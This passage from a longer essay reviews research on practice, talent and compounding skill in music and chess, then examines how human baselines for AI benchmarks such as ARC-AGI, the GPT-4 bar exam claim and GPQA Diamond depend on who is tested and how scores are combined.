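Ericsson and Harwell argue that the 2014 analysis by Macnamara and colleagues measured the wrong thing. By their definition, deliberate practice requires a qualified teacher who sets individual goals, and exercises that give the student immediate feedback and a chance to try again and improve. Macnamara and colleagues included any structured activity meant to improve performance. One study in their analysis counted the hours that nursing students spent in lectures and seminars. Another, on athletes, included time spent watching the sport on television.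 State-level athletes watched nearly twice as much as international athletes, who had eight times as many hours of individual coaching.

Ericsson and Harwell kept only 14 results, including some for "purposeful practice", in which people train alone towards specific goals without regular guidance from a teacher. Practice explained 29% of the variance in performance in these studies, or 61% after correcting for measurement error. The correction divides the raw share by the reliability of each measure, where 1 is perfectly consistent. They assumed a reliability of 0.6 for remembered practice and 0.8 for performance, and 0.29 ÷ (0.6 × 0.8) is about 0.6.

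Much of that 61% therefore depends on how badly people remember their practice. Hambrick and colleagues point out that Ericsson previously put the reliability of these estimates at 0.7 to 0.8. If both measures have a reliability of 0.8, the share falls to 46%. But a reliability of 0.6 is not absurd, because most checks on people's memories cover recent practice, and people probably remember their childhood practice less well.

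Ericsson was right that lectures and television don't belong in a test of his theory, since including them could hide a real effect. His stricter definition of deliberate practice is harder to defend, because the original violin study counted all solitary practice, whether or not a teacher had designed it. Ericsson also rejected several studies that he had earlier cited as support for deliberate practice. He once described a chess study as "the most compelling and detailed evidence" for it, but later reclassified the players' training as purposeful practice.

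The distinction also seems to make little difference to the results. In the 2019 reanalysis, performance correlated at 0.56 with deliberate practice and 0.51 with purposeful practice, a gap that could easily be chance. In the Cleveland study, teacher-designed practice explained 23% of the variance, slightly less than the 26% explained by all solitary practice.

In music and games, practice seems to explain at least a fifth of the differences in skill between people, and perhaps half or more if people remember poorly how much they practised. Ericsson's higher estimate is no reason to think that long careers alone produce better workers, because he and Harwell classify simply doing one's job as "naive practice", the least effective kind.

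### Twins who practised different amounts

Researchers can use identical twins to separate the effects of practice from those of inheritance, because the twins have the same genes and usually grow up in the same home. If practice improves an ability, the twin who practised more should be better at it. In 2014 Miriam Mosing, Fredrik Ullén and colleagues used this method to study musical ability. *Auditory affective processing, musicality, and the development of misophonic reactions* summarises the evidence as showing that identical twins who had practised different amounts had similar ability.

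*Why Is an Early Start of Training Related to Musical Skills* (2020) also found that identical twins who began lessons earlier than their co-twins had no more musical aptitude as adults. But the twins started only a year and a half apart on average, so we can't infer much from the study about starting ten years earlier.

These studies tested whether people could hear differences in rhythm, melody and pitch, not how well they played an instrument. A twin with thousands of hours at the piano will surely play it better than one who never learned. *Testing the Deliberate Practice Theory* (2024) reports that such listening scores predict 19% of the variance in real-life musical achievement and 13% in a test of precise musical timing. The twin results are therefore good evidence that practice does little for a basic musical ear, but weak evidence about how much it improves playing.

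Mosing and colleagues also found that the inclination to practise is partly heritable. Hambrick and colleagues report a heritability of around 50% for accumulated music practice, meaning that genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in hours among the twins. Children with a good ear may enjoy music more, and teachers may be more willing to take them on. If so, hours of practice are partly a result of talent, and attributing their whole effect to training overstates its contribution.

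Genetic influence can also depend on how much people practise, so no fixed percentage of musical skill comes from genes. In another twin study that Hambrick and colleagues describe, the heritability of musical accomplishment was 43% among people who practised and 1% among those who didn't. *Gene-environment interaction in expertise acquisition* likewise found a stronger link between practice and musical expertise in people with a higher genetic predisposition for cognitive ability.

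Ericsson and Harwell object that, apart from height and body size, genetic effects have so far explained very little of the variance in expert performance. This is a fair criticism of claims to have found a single gene for chess skill, but it is less persuasive against the twin studies, because a trait can be highly heritable through many genetic variants that each have a tiny effect.

Tests of ability also suggest that talent matters. In one study of pianists, those with a better working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, were better at sight-reading than others who had practised as much. The advantage was as large among pianists with thousands of hours of practice as among beginners. In another study, general intelligence explained about 30% of the differences in how quickly people with little or no musical experience learned a simple piano piece.

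### Hours needed to reach chess master

Chess is useful for studying practice because players have official ratings and "master" is a recognised standard, reached by about the top 1% of a country's tournament players. Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli asked 104 players, recruited through a Buenos Aires chess club, how much they had practised, and used records to find when the masters among them had reached that level. *Answering research questions without calculating the mean* explains that if practice is what makes a master, masters should have needed similar amounts of it.

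Players needed between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of solitary study and group practice combined, nearly an eightfold difference. Counting only solitary study, which Ericsson considered more relevant, the range was 1,612 to 14,196 hours, almost a ninefold difference.

Ericsson and Harwell suspect that some of the slower players spent years playing socially and studying only occasionally. They may well be right, and memory errors would widen the range further. Each extreme also comes from a single player. But these problems would have to be very large to reduce an eightfold difference to a small one. The study also leaves out people who practised for years and never became masters.

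Even the fastest player to become a chess master needed thousands of hours of practice. Ericsson and colleagues cite research from 1973 showing that nobody had become a grandmaster, a higher title than master, without about a decade of intense preparation. Bobby Fischer took about nine years. The Hungarian educator Polgár trained his three daughters in chess from an early age, and by 1992 they ranked first, second and sixth among the world's women. Their success is impressive evidence for early training, but Ericsson and colleagues acknowledge that the sisters also shared their parents' genes.

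### What a career expert's score measures

Suppose two career experts both score 80 on the invented translation test, but one needed 3,000 hours of practice to reach that score and the other needed 20,000. An agency that needs a contract translated can treat them as equals, and a machine that scores 80 has matched them both. But the first expert would probably learn a new language much faster, and the test doesn't show whether the machine could learn one that quickly.

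Talent, training and persistence all contribute to a career expert's score, but the score can't show how much each contributed. They affect one another, since talented people are more likely to practise and people who make progress are more likely to continue. The psychologist Robert Sternberg suggested in 1996 that how much people practise may partly reflect their ability, because people stop doing what they don't do well. By the time a tester recruits experts, many of those who found the work hardest have already left.

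This makes it hard to use "the typical adult after suitable training" as a human benchmark. Testers can't work out that person's score by taking an expert's score and subtracting an allowance for talent. They would have to train a random group of adults, which would take years for many professions.

Years of experience are a poor way to choose experts. Ericsson and Harwell describe a study in which professional pianists aged 52 to 68 had practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours, compared with 17,927 for young experts. The older pianists performed no better than the young experts on musical tasks. Ageing may have cancelled out some of the benefit of their extra practice, and much of that practice had maintained skills they already had. A tester who wants a benchmark of expert translation would do better to check the quality of candidates' past translations than to require ten years in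 the job.

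## How skill and advantage compound over a career

Ten more years in the job could make a translator much better or no better. People who expect a large improvement sometimes compare skill to savings that earn interest. Skill compounds when present skill or advantage speeds up later gains, so a translator who already knows a lot of Portuguese would learn more in the coming year than a weaker colleague.

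### Gains on a growing base

Suppose two translators both start at a skill level of 1, and one improves by 5% a year and the other by 8%. If each year's gain is a percentage of their starting skill, they reach 2.0 and 2.6 after 20 years. If it is a percentage of their current skill, the gains compound, and they reach 2.65 (1.05²⁰) and 4.66 (1.08²⁰).

| Years | 5%, fixed base | 8%, fixed base | Ratio | 5%, growing base | 8%, growing base | Ratio |
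|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.20 | 1.63 | 2.16 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.30 | 2.65 | 4.66 | 1.76 |
| 40 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 1.40 | 7.04 | 21.7 | 3.09 |

The gap widens whether the base is fixed or growing, so a widening gap doesn't prove compounding. But on a fixed base the faster learner can never be more than 1.6 times as good as the slower one (8 divided by 5), however long they both work, while on a growing base that ratio has no limit.

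A head start matters less than a higher growth rate. If one translator begins with 10% more skill than another and both improve by 5% a year, she is still only 10% ahead after 20 years. A small early lead becomes a large one only if better performers also improve by a higher percentage, perhaps because they get better teachers.

All this assumes a scale on which 2 means twice as good as 1, and few measures of skill work like that. Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise and fall with their results. An average tournament player has about 1,500 points and a grandmaster over 2,500. The system treats a 400-point lead as odds of ten to one. If a player gains 40 points a year, her rating rises in a straight line, but her odds against an opponent whose rating stays the same multiply by 1.26 every year. Her skill compounds if we measure it by odds but not if we measure it by rating.

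### The power law of practice

People who repeat a single task usually improve quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Psychologists often describe this with the power law of practice. Gaschler, Progscha and colleagues (2014), in *Playing off the curve*, write it for chess as:

rating = A − B × T^(−C)

Here T is the number of years a player has competed in tournaments, A is the rating the player is approaching, B is the gap between A and the player's rating in year 1, and C sets how fast that gap closes. In one of their examples, A is 2,200, B is 1,000 and C is 0.3. Each doubling of T then leaves 81% of the gap (2^(−0.3) ≈ 0.81).

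| Year | Rating | Gap to 2,200 | Gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,000 | – |
| 2 | 1,388 | 812 | 188 |
| 4 | 1,540 | 660 | 152 |
| 8 | 1,664 | 536 | 124 |
| 16 | 1,765 | 435 | 101 |

Each doubling of practice brings a smaller gain than the one before and takes twice as long. This player gains 188 points in the second year but only about 13 a year between years 8 and 16. Halving the gap takes about ten times as much practice.

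Some psychologists prefer an exponential curve to the power law. On an exponential curve, a learner closes the same share of the remaining gap every year. A player who starts at 1,000, is heading for 1,500 and closes 20% of the gap each year gains 100 points in the first year and 80 in the second. Gaschler and colleagues cite a reanalysis in which the exponential curve fitted individual learners better in 33 of 40 data sets. The power law may be popular partly because researchers often average many people's results before fitting a curve. On both curves, gains shrink over time, whereas compounding would make them grow.

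### How returns can grow before they shrink

Unlike people in a laboratory experiment, people in a career keep moving on to new tasks. Suppose a translator needs 100 days to master restaurant menus, and each kind of document she masters cuts the time for the next by 10%. The second kind takes 90 days and the tenth takes 39. Her progress on each kind slows with practice, as the power law predicts, but she masters each new kind faster than the last. The 10% reduction can't continue forever, because she could then master infinitely many kinds of document in 1,000 days.

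Other people can also help her improve faster. Once she is good, an agency gives her harder contracts, better editors check her work, and she may enjoy the job enough to study in the evenings. A colleague who still translates menus may well level off. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* similarly distinguishes simple tasks, in which people improve quickly and then level off, from complex ones, in which skill develops slowly and depends heavily on a person's abilities.

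German chess records provide some evidence of growing returns. Gaschler and colleagues followed 1,383 players who entered their first tournaments between the ages of 6 and 20 and kept competing for at least ten years. They fitted a power curve and an exponential curve to each player's first five years. The exponential curve fitted better for 88% of players and predicted later ratings better for 62%. But neither curve had the right shape for many players. Among children who started young, yearly rating gains grew for the first few years before shrinking. Playing more games can't fully explain this, because their gain per game also rose.

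That pattern would appear if early learning made later learning easier, but there are other possible explanations. Between the ages of eight and eleven, a child becomes able to read chess books, travel to tournaments and plan her own training. The records also leave out practice outside tournaments, which may have increased. The increasing returns could therefore come from growing up as much as from chess skill.

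Gaschler and colleagues also sorted the players by how much they had improved in their first three years. The slowest third had lost a few points on average. They later closed some of the gap but were still behind the fastest third in year ten, so among ordinary club players an early lead tends to last.

### The multiplier model

*Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects* (Flynn and Dickens, 2001) uses basketball to illustrate a model of how a small advantage in talent can become a large one in skill. A child who is slightly taller and quicker than average plays a little better, enjoys the game more and therefore plays more often. The extra practice makes her better still, so she gets onto the school team and receives professional coaching.

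Suppose the child's natural advantage adds 10 points to her lead every year, and half of each year's lead carries over into the next through extra play and coaching. Her lead is 10 points in the first year, 15 in the second and 17.5 in the third, and it approaches 20. If 80% carries over, it approaches 50. In general, the lead approaches the yearly advantage divided by 1 − f, where f is the share that carries over.

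Now suppose another child has no natural advantage but gets one year of special coaching worth 10 points. Half of the lead carries over each year, so it falls to 5 points the next year and 2.5 the year after. Flynn and Dickens use the same reasoning to explain why enrichment programmes raise children's IQ scores but the effects fade once the children leave. Most changes in a person's surroundings are temporary, unlike the influence of their genes.

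A lead levels off unless f is 1 or more, in which case it grows without limit, as in the example of compounding translators. The multiplier model can therefore explain how a modest advantage becomes a big one without implying that experts keep pulling further ahead throughout their careers.

Flynn and Dickens built the model to solve a puzzle about IQ. Studies of relatives suggested that genes accounted for as much as 75% of the variance in adult IQ, yet in many countries each generation outscored the last by 9 to 20 points, too fast for genetic change to explain. For environment to explain the gains, on the usual calculation, the new generation's average surroundings would have had to match the best 0.1% of the old generation's. Flynn and Dickens argue that identical twins raised apart still seek out similar books, teachers and hobbies, so twin studies attribute to genes effects that come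 through practice and schooling. This also complicates the twin studies of music, in which the inclination to practise was partly heritable.

An advantage can also compound across a whole group. When television made basketball popular, more people played, a few learned to shoot with either hand, and everyone who wanted to keep up had to learn it too. Flynn and Dickens call this the social multiplier. They show that such feedback could produce IQ gains as large as those observed, but they offer only tentative guesses about what started it. Their model is therefore better evidence that compounding is possible than a measure of how much occurs.

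### Recognition in science

Advantages can also build up without any change in skill. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described in *The Matthew Effect in Science* how famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. He named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, "unto every one that hath shall be given". His evidence came mostly from interviews with Nobel laureates, who said that readers remembered their names on joint papers and forgot the others. When two people made the same discovery independently, the better-known one usually got the credit. Merton believed the laureates partly because they benefited from the effect they described.

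Recognition then brings better facilities and more chances to do research. Merton also cites studies in which scientists who were recognized for early work were more productive later. Recognition may have made them more productive, or the scientists who earned it early may have been better to begin with.

Counts of papers or prizes therefore tend to exaggerate differences in ability between scientists. One physics laureate told Merton's colleague Harriet Zuckerman that he had once lost credit to famous people and was now probably getting credit for things others had worked out.

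Prizes are also an imprecise way to define a reference group. The French Academy has 40 seats, and Merton lists Descartes, Molière and Rousseau among the writers who never had one. He calls their position "the 41st chair", and says that many scientists without a Nobel prize have contributed as much as some of the winners. Who counts in a benchmark of Nobel laureates, such as Amodei's, therefore depends partly on how many prizes were available each year.

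### Ability and practice in chess careers

If more able people learn more from each hour of practice, their skill grows faster throughout their careers, like that of the translator who improves by 8%. *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development throughout the life span* (Vaci, Edelsbrunner and Stern, 2019) examines this in the careers of Austrian chess players. With the same amount of practice, the more intelligent players improved faster, reached a higher peak and held off decline in old age.

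In *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?*, the independent statistician Bruno Wiesend (2022) describes a study of 90 chess players who took intelligence tests once, in 2003 or 2004. The researchers had the players' ratings every six months from 1994 to 2016 and measured practice by the number of tournament games they played. A model in which the effects of age, practice and numerical intelligence could depend on one another accounted for 47.0% of the variation in ratings, compared with 10.7% for a model without those interactions.

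Wiesend thinks the result is wrong. The players had answered announcements that offered information about their own intelligence, which may have attracted an unusual group. His more serious objection is that the model treated about 20 ratings from the same player as if they came from 20 different people. This makes the results look more certain than they are, and it confuses whether people who play a lot are better with whether playing more makes a given person better.

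The original data are not public, so Wiesend tried the method on 90 German players. When he ignored differences between individuals, players who played 60 games a year appeared to do much better than those who played 20. Once he gave each player a separate curve, the number of games made a moderate difference in youth and none in adulthood. He had no intelligence scores for these players, so he couldn't test the main finding of Vaci and colleagues. The journal declined to change the paper. Wiesend's objection still seems strong enough that the 47% should not carry much weight.

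Better evidence comes from a much larger study, although the effect is small. *Gene-environment interaction in expertise acquisition* covers about 3,800 Swedish adults, among whom one SD more musical practice went with 0.67 SD more musical achievement on average. That figure rises to about 0.72 at most for people one SD above average on a genetic score for cognitive performance, and falls to about 0.62 for people one SD below. The genetic scores predict only 4% to 6% of the variance in tested ability, so ability itself could matter more than this. It is reasonable to think that able people get more out of practice, but neither study shows how quickly this pulls them ahead over a career.

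### Experience without improvement

Many people, like Ericsson's typesetters, stop improving long before they retire. One reason is that ordinary work is an inefficient way to learn. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* uses records of 44,213 players on Chess.com. They spent more than 90% of their time playing games, yet activities closer to deliberate practice improved their play 3.61 times as much for the same effort. The players chose their own activities, so the keenest learners may have done more of the useful ones. Even so, a person could play for years and improve less than someone who studied for a few months.

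Professionals also need to find out when they are wrong. A doctor who sends a patient home and never hears what happened can repeat the same mistake for 30 years. According to *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, doctors need plenty of accurate feedback to become experts. Skill doesn't compound in a job that repeats the same work every year, because compounding requires what someone learns in one year to make learning easier in the next.

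Knowledge can also lose its value. *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity* studies professional players of shogi, or Japanese chess. After AI programs spread through the game, young players won more often than before and older players less often. The older players may have been slower to adopt the new methods, or the programs may have made some of their accumulated knowledge obsolete.

### Early stars and later champions

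*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) concludes that exceptional young performers and exceptional adults are nearly 90% different people. If early advantages compounded throughout a career, the two groups should mostly be the same people. The paper draws on 19 datasets covering 34,839 top adult performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, chess players and composers.

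That percentage is easy to misread because it is a share of everyone in the two groups combined. In sport, 82% of athletes who competed internationally as juniors never did so as adults, and 72% of international adult athletes had not done so as juniors. Out of 100 international juniors, then, 18 would compete internationally as adults. Those 18 would be 28% of the adult group, which would have about 64 members. The two groups would contain 146 different people, and 18 of them, or 12%, would belong to both.

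Early stars still have a far better chance of reaching the top as adults than other young athletes do. The odds of reaching international adult championships were about 49 times as high for athletes who had reached international junior championships as for those who had not. Most adult champions come from the second group only because it contains more than 99% of young athletes.

Some of the overlaps are also low because the groups being compared differ in size. Güllich and colleagues report that children in the top 1% for cognitive ability and adults in the top 5% for earnings are 99% different people. But the second group is five times as large as the first, so the two would be 80% different even if every one of those children became a top earner.

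Güllich and colleagues compared world-class adults with others just below them, such as Nobel laureates with nominees who never won. In each field with suitable data, the very best had progressed more slowly early on. Chess players who ranked in the world's top three over a decade were 48 Elo points ahead of those ranked fourth to tenth at their peak, but had been 62 points behind them at age 14. The chess comparison includes only 24 players, but the athletics data show the same pattern across 508 world-class and 420 national-class athletes.

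The very best had also practised more widely. World-class athletes had played two other sports on average, over nine years of childhood and adolescence, and had trained less in their main sport than national-class athletes had. Across athletics, science and music, the difference in broader practice was between 0.39 and 0.58 SD. Güllich and colleagues suggest three possible reasons:

- People who try several fields are more likely to find one that suits them.
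- Varied practice may make them better learners, which would be compounding of a slower and broader kind.
- They may run less risk of injury or burnout.

Güllich and colleagues argue that regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme the next time, can't explain why the best adults were behind as children. That's reasonable, but the pattern might still be an artefact of selection. Suppose sports federations keep supporting former child stars after they stop improving, while late starters stay in the sport only if they improve very fast. The national-class group would then contain many former stars with modest peaks, even if early training had never held anybody back.

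I am also wary of advising parents to cut a child's training based on this evidence, because nobody assigned the people studied to broad or narrow practice.

Many of the world-class performers had still trained hard in their own field and been better than most children their age. The comparison covers only the best and nearly best adults, so it offers little evidence about what separates a career expert from the general population.

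### What copying changes

Human experts become skilled by specializing, so their expertise is narrow. Someone who spends 20 years mastering legal translation can't spend those years learning surgery. Their skill also fades, and it is lost when their career ends. According to *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology*, chess experts decline after their peak roughly in proportion to how much they had improved before it, then level off in later life. Their successors can learn from books and teachers, but each still has to start as a beginner.

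A developer can copy a trained program, and every copy starts with all of the original's skill. Chess engines had overtaken every human player by the mid-2000s, as Bilalić, Graf and Vaci note in *Computers and chess masters*. The best 20 humans improved, perhaps by training with engines, but the quality of their decisions rose by only about 2% between the mid-1990s and 2010. Meanwhile, anyone with a computer could run an engine as strong as the best one on sale.

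A test of one machine against one expert leaves out how much harder it is for an employer to get a second expert than a second machine. An agency with one excellent translator might need years to find or train another. If it has a program that translates just as well, it can run a second copy for the price of the computing. But copying doesn't raise quality. A hundred copies of the hypothetical machine that scored 60 would each still score 60 and make the same mistakes, whereas a second human translator might catch some of the first one's.

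## How test results change with the people tested

The human score published beside an AI test depends on who took the test and how the testers combined the individual results. The ARC-AGI puzzles are a good example, because the ARC Prize Foundation designed them to be easy for ordinary people and has published unusually detailed records of their results. In the first two versions, each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

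### One person's 98% and a panel's 100%

ARC Prize's leaderboard has listed humans at 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2, but the two figures measure different things, and ARC-AGI-2 is harder for people.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 98% came from one of two people who attempted the first version's hidden puzzles. The other scored 97%. The paper lists the lack of better human data among that version's weaknesses, since two testers can't show what a typical person would score.

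LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, tested 1,729 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk on the 800 public puzzles. Most participants received five puzzles and had three attempts at each, for $10 and a possible $1 bonus. They solved 76.2% of the training puzzles on average and 64.2% of the harder evaluation puzzles. The evaluation results alone can support very different human scores:

| Statistic for the 400 evaluation puzzles | Human score |
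|---|---|
| Average, one attempt | 47.8% |
| Average, two attempts | 60.2% |
| Average, three attempts | 64.2% |
| Puzzles that at least one participant solved | 98.8% |

The last row combines the attempts of about ten people on each puzzle. Individual results varied widely. About a third of the participants solved every evaluation puzzle they tried, and a sixth solved none. A quarter of the participants dropped out before the end, so the three-attempt average could be anywhere from 56%, if the puzzles they skipped count as failures, to 69%, if they count as successes.

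In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, well above the crowd workers' average and well below the two testers' scores. The crowd workers had attempted public puzzles, which people generally find easier than the private ones, so o3's lead over them was probably larger than the difference in scores.

For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in person. They paid each person $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. Some puzzles have more than one test grid, and a puzzle was kept only if at least two people solved one or more of its grids within two attempts. The 100% on the leaderboard means that every puzzle on the test met this requirement, which would be true however badly individual people did.

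Suppose ten people take a test of ten puzzles. Each person solves two, and each puzzle has two solvers. Every person scores 20%, but the panel scores 100% if it gets credit for each puzzle that at least two members solved.

Real participants did much better than that, but they solved only 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% if each puzzle counts equally. Both figures include easy puzzles meant for training. On the semi-private puzzles that ARC Prize uses to score commercial models, roughly five of the nine or ten people who tried a puzzle solved it, so the average participant would score about 50%.

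Some of the puzzles may be harder than the rule suggests. If only one person in ten can solve a puzzle, there is still a 26% chance that two or more of the ten people who try it will succeed, so designers who write enough such puzzles will keep some of them.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. That was probably about 40 points above the average human participant, since Chollet and colleagues matched the hidden sets for difficulty to within a percentage point of human accuracy. It was still below the 100% that the leaderboard lists for humans.

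### What people scored on ARC-AGI-3

The third version replaces the grids with 135 small video games. Each has several levels, and players have to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They could play each game only once, because the test measures how quickly people learn something new. Nobody told them that the games were a test for AI.

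These people had no special training, but they weren't a representative sample of adults. They lived near San Francisco and were free for a 90-minute session, which *ARC-AGI-3* says took place on a Monday, Wednesday or Friday.

The pay may also have affected the results. Some participants rushed through the games and abandoned hard ones to look for easier ones. The designers attributed this to a misunderstanding of the incentives and excluded those sessions, although skipping hard games is a sensible strategy for someone who earns $5 per game. Among the attempts they kept, the median failed attempt lasted just under six minutes, although the testers didn't ask people to wrap up until 20 minutes had passed. Many players evidently gave up before time ran out, and a larger bonus might have kept them going.

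ARC Prize has released the results for 25 public games. They cover 342 plays, and in 145 of them, or 42%, the player completed the whole game. The success rate varied a lot between games:

| Game | Plays | Completed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |

One game, lp85, accounts for almost a sixth of all plays but hardly affects the overall result. If every game counts equally, the average completion rate is 45%. ARC Prize's statement that the games are "100% solvable by humans" is correct because at least two people completed each game, but most attempts failed. The public games are easier than the hidden ones that AI models have to play.

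### The efficiency formula

A machine's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs. Thinking doesn't count as an action, only moves that affect the game. For each completed level, the score is:

level score = (human baseline actions ÷ machine's actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Because the ratio of human to machine actions is squared, machines that find the answer by trying everything get low scores. A machine that uses about 1.4 times as many actions as the baseline scores 50%, so that score doesn't mean it is half as efficient as a human.

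ARC Prize's scoring rules cap the score for each level at 115%. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the cap too, which would allow 132%, but the accompanying text also gives 115%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on, for a total of 15. A player who completes only the first four can score at most 10/15, or 67%, however efficiently they play.

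With this limit applied to the published plays, people would have averaged at most about 64% across the 25 games, even if every player had matched the human baseline on each level they completed. ARC Prize lists only the ten best plays of each game, so this estimate credits the rest with as many levels as the list allows. The true average must be lower, because many players used more actions than the baseline. A machine that scores 100% has therefore done far better than the average participant.

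### Who enters the median

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The designers left out the best player to avoid basing the benchmark on a freak result. In April they replaced the second-best player with the median player on each level.

ARC Prize made the change because luck affected scores too much. In at least one level, an early choice that players had no way to judge could rule out the shortest solution. When the baseline was a near-perfect run, one unlucky choice could lower a good player's score a lot. ARC Prize also raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%, so that players who beat the baseline on most levels could make up for one poor result.

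Since only the people who finish a level enter the ranking, the effect of the change depends on how many finish. When that number is even, the baseline is the slower of the middle two. The last levels of four public games show the difference, if all the published plays count:

| Game | Tried the game | Finished the last level | Baseline before April | Baseline since April | Share of all players the new baseline beats |
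|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 2nd | 6th | 40% |
| vc33 | 10 | 6 | 2nd | 4th | 60% |
| ka59 | 10 | 3 | 2nd | 2nd | 80% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 2nd | 2nd | 86% |

The change made the benchmark much easier to meet on levels that everyone completed, but had no effect on levels that only two or three people completed. Most people complete the first levels of a game, so the machine is compared with a fairly typical participant there. On the last level, which counts most towards the score, it may be compared with one of the best two or three participants.

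If the ranking included everyone who tried, the median player would have no number of actions to compare with on levels that fewer than half the players completed. ARC Prize's method is a reasonable way to measure efficiency, but "the median player among those who finished" would be a more accurate name for the benchmark. ARC Prize says the two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point, for both people and machines.

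### GPT-6 Astra under two setups

The machine's setup made a much bigger difference. The best model scored 0.5% when the test launched in March 2026. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% on the 55 semi-private games with one setup and 99.9% with another. The games and the human baseline were the same for both scores.

The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. Between moves, the Standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and it condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them. OpenAI had already found that these two features tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

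ARC Prize now publishes both scores, and keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's models the same interface. For a comparison with people, the Provider Adapter seems fairer, because people at the testing centre could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier without relying on notes.

Even Astra's score of 62.7% is probably better than the average participant's would be. The ceiling for people was about 64% on the public games, and they would presumably have done worse on the harder semi-private ones. A headline that put Astra's 62.7% beside "humans: 100%" would suggest that Astra did worse than the average participant.

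With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. The score leaves out most of that lead, because a machine reaches the 115% cap once it uses 7% fewer actions than the baseline. The score also doesn't show how Astra compares with the best human players. To find out, ARC Prize could compare Astra with the fewest actions anyone needed on each level, which it already records. This benchmark would be a composite of several people, because the best player on one level is often not the best on the next.

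Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or $340 a game, while a participant cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

A 2023 claim about OpenAI's GPT-4 shows how much a machine's percentile can change while its score stays the same. At the model's launch, OpenAI announced that it had passed a simulated US bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The Uniform Bar Exam, which many states use to license lawyers, has a multiple-choice half and a written half. GPT-4 scored 298, and the usual pass mark is 270.

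The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI didn't explain where its figure came from. Martínez (2024), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, found that it roughly matched a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. Martínez then compared GPT-4's score with those of other groups:

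| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve, took the average for first-time candidates from official data and worked out the standard deviation from New York's pass rate. The paper gives the bottom-left figure as the 48th percentile in its summary and the 45th in its results. The 45th fits the other numbers better. If a score of 298 is at the 62nd percentile and the mean is 287.6, the standard deviation is about 34 points, which puts about 30% of first-time candidates below the pass mark. On those figures, GPT-4 beat 32 of every 70 candidates who passed, or about 46%.

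VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the simulated exam rejected Martínez's conclusion. The February comparison is still hard to defend as a description of "test takers" in general. The best alternative comparison group depends on the question. In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez recommended first-time candidates, or those who passed if the aim is a comparison with actual lawyers.

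But people who have just passed the bar exam are only starting out as lawyers, so none of the four groups consists of career experts. The written half of the exam is closer to legal work than the multiple-choice questions are, and GPT-4 scored only at the 15th percentile on it among those who passed. Martínez also doubted the essay score because the graders had not followed the official procedure. Later models are far more capable than GPT-4, so the case is now more useful for its method than as evidence about AI and law.

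### Questions chosen by who got them right

Testers can also change a human score by choosing questions according to how people answered them. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, designed to be hard to answer with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the human results. People with, or studying for, a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after allowing for errors they identified afterwards. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, despite spending more than half an hour on average with full access to the web. Someone guessing at random would average 25%.

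AI companies usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question got into Diamond only if both of the experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts answered incorrectly. Those experts therefore scored 100% on Diamond by definition. A new group of experts might score lower, because some of the original correct answers were lucky guesses or were to questions within the expert's own specialism.

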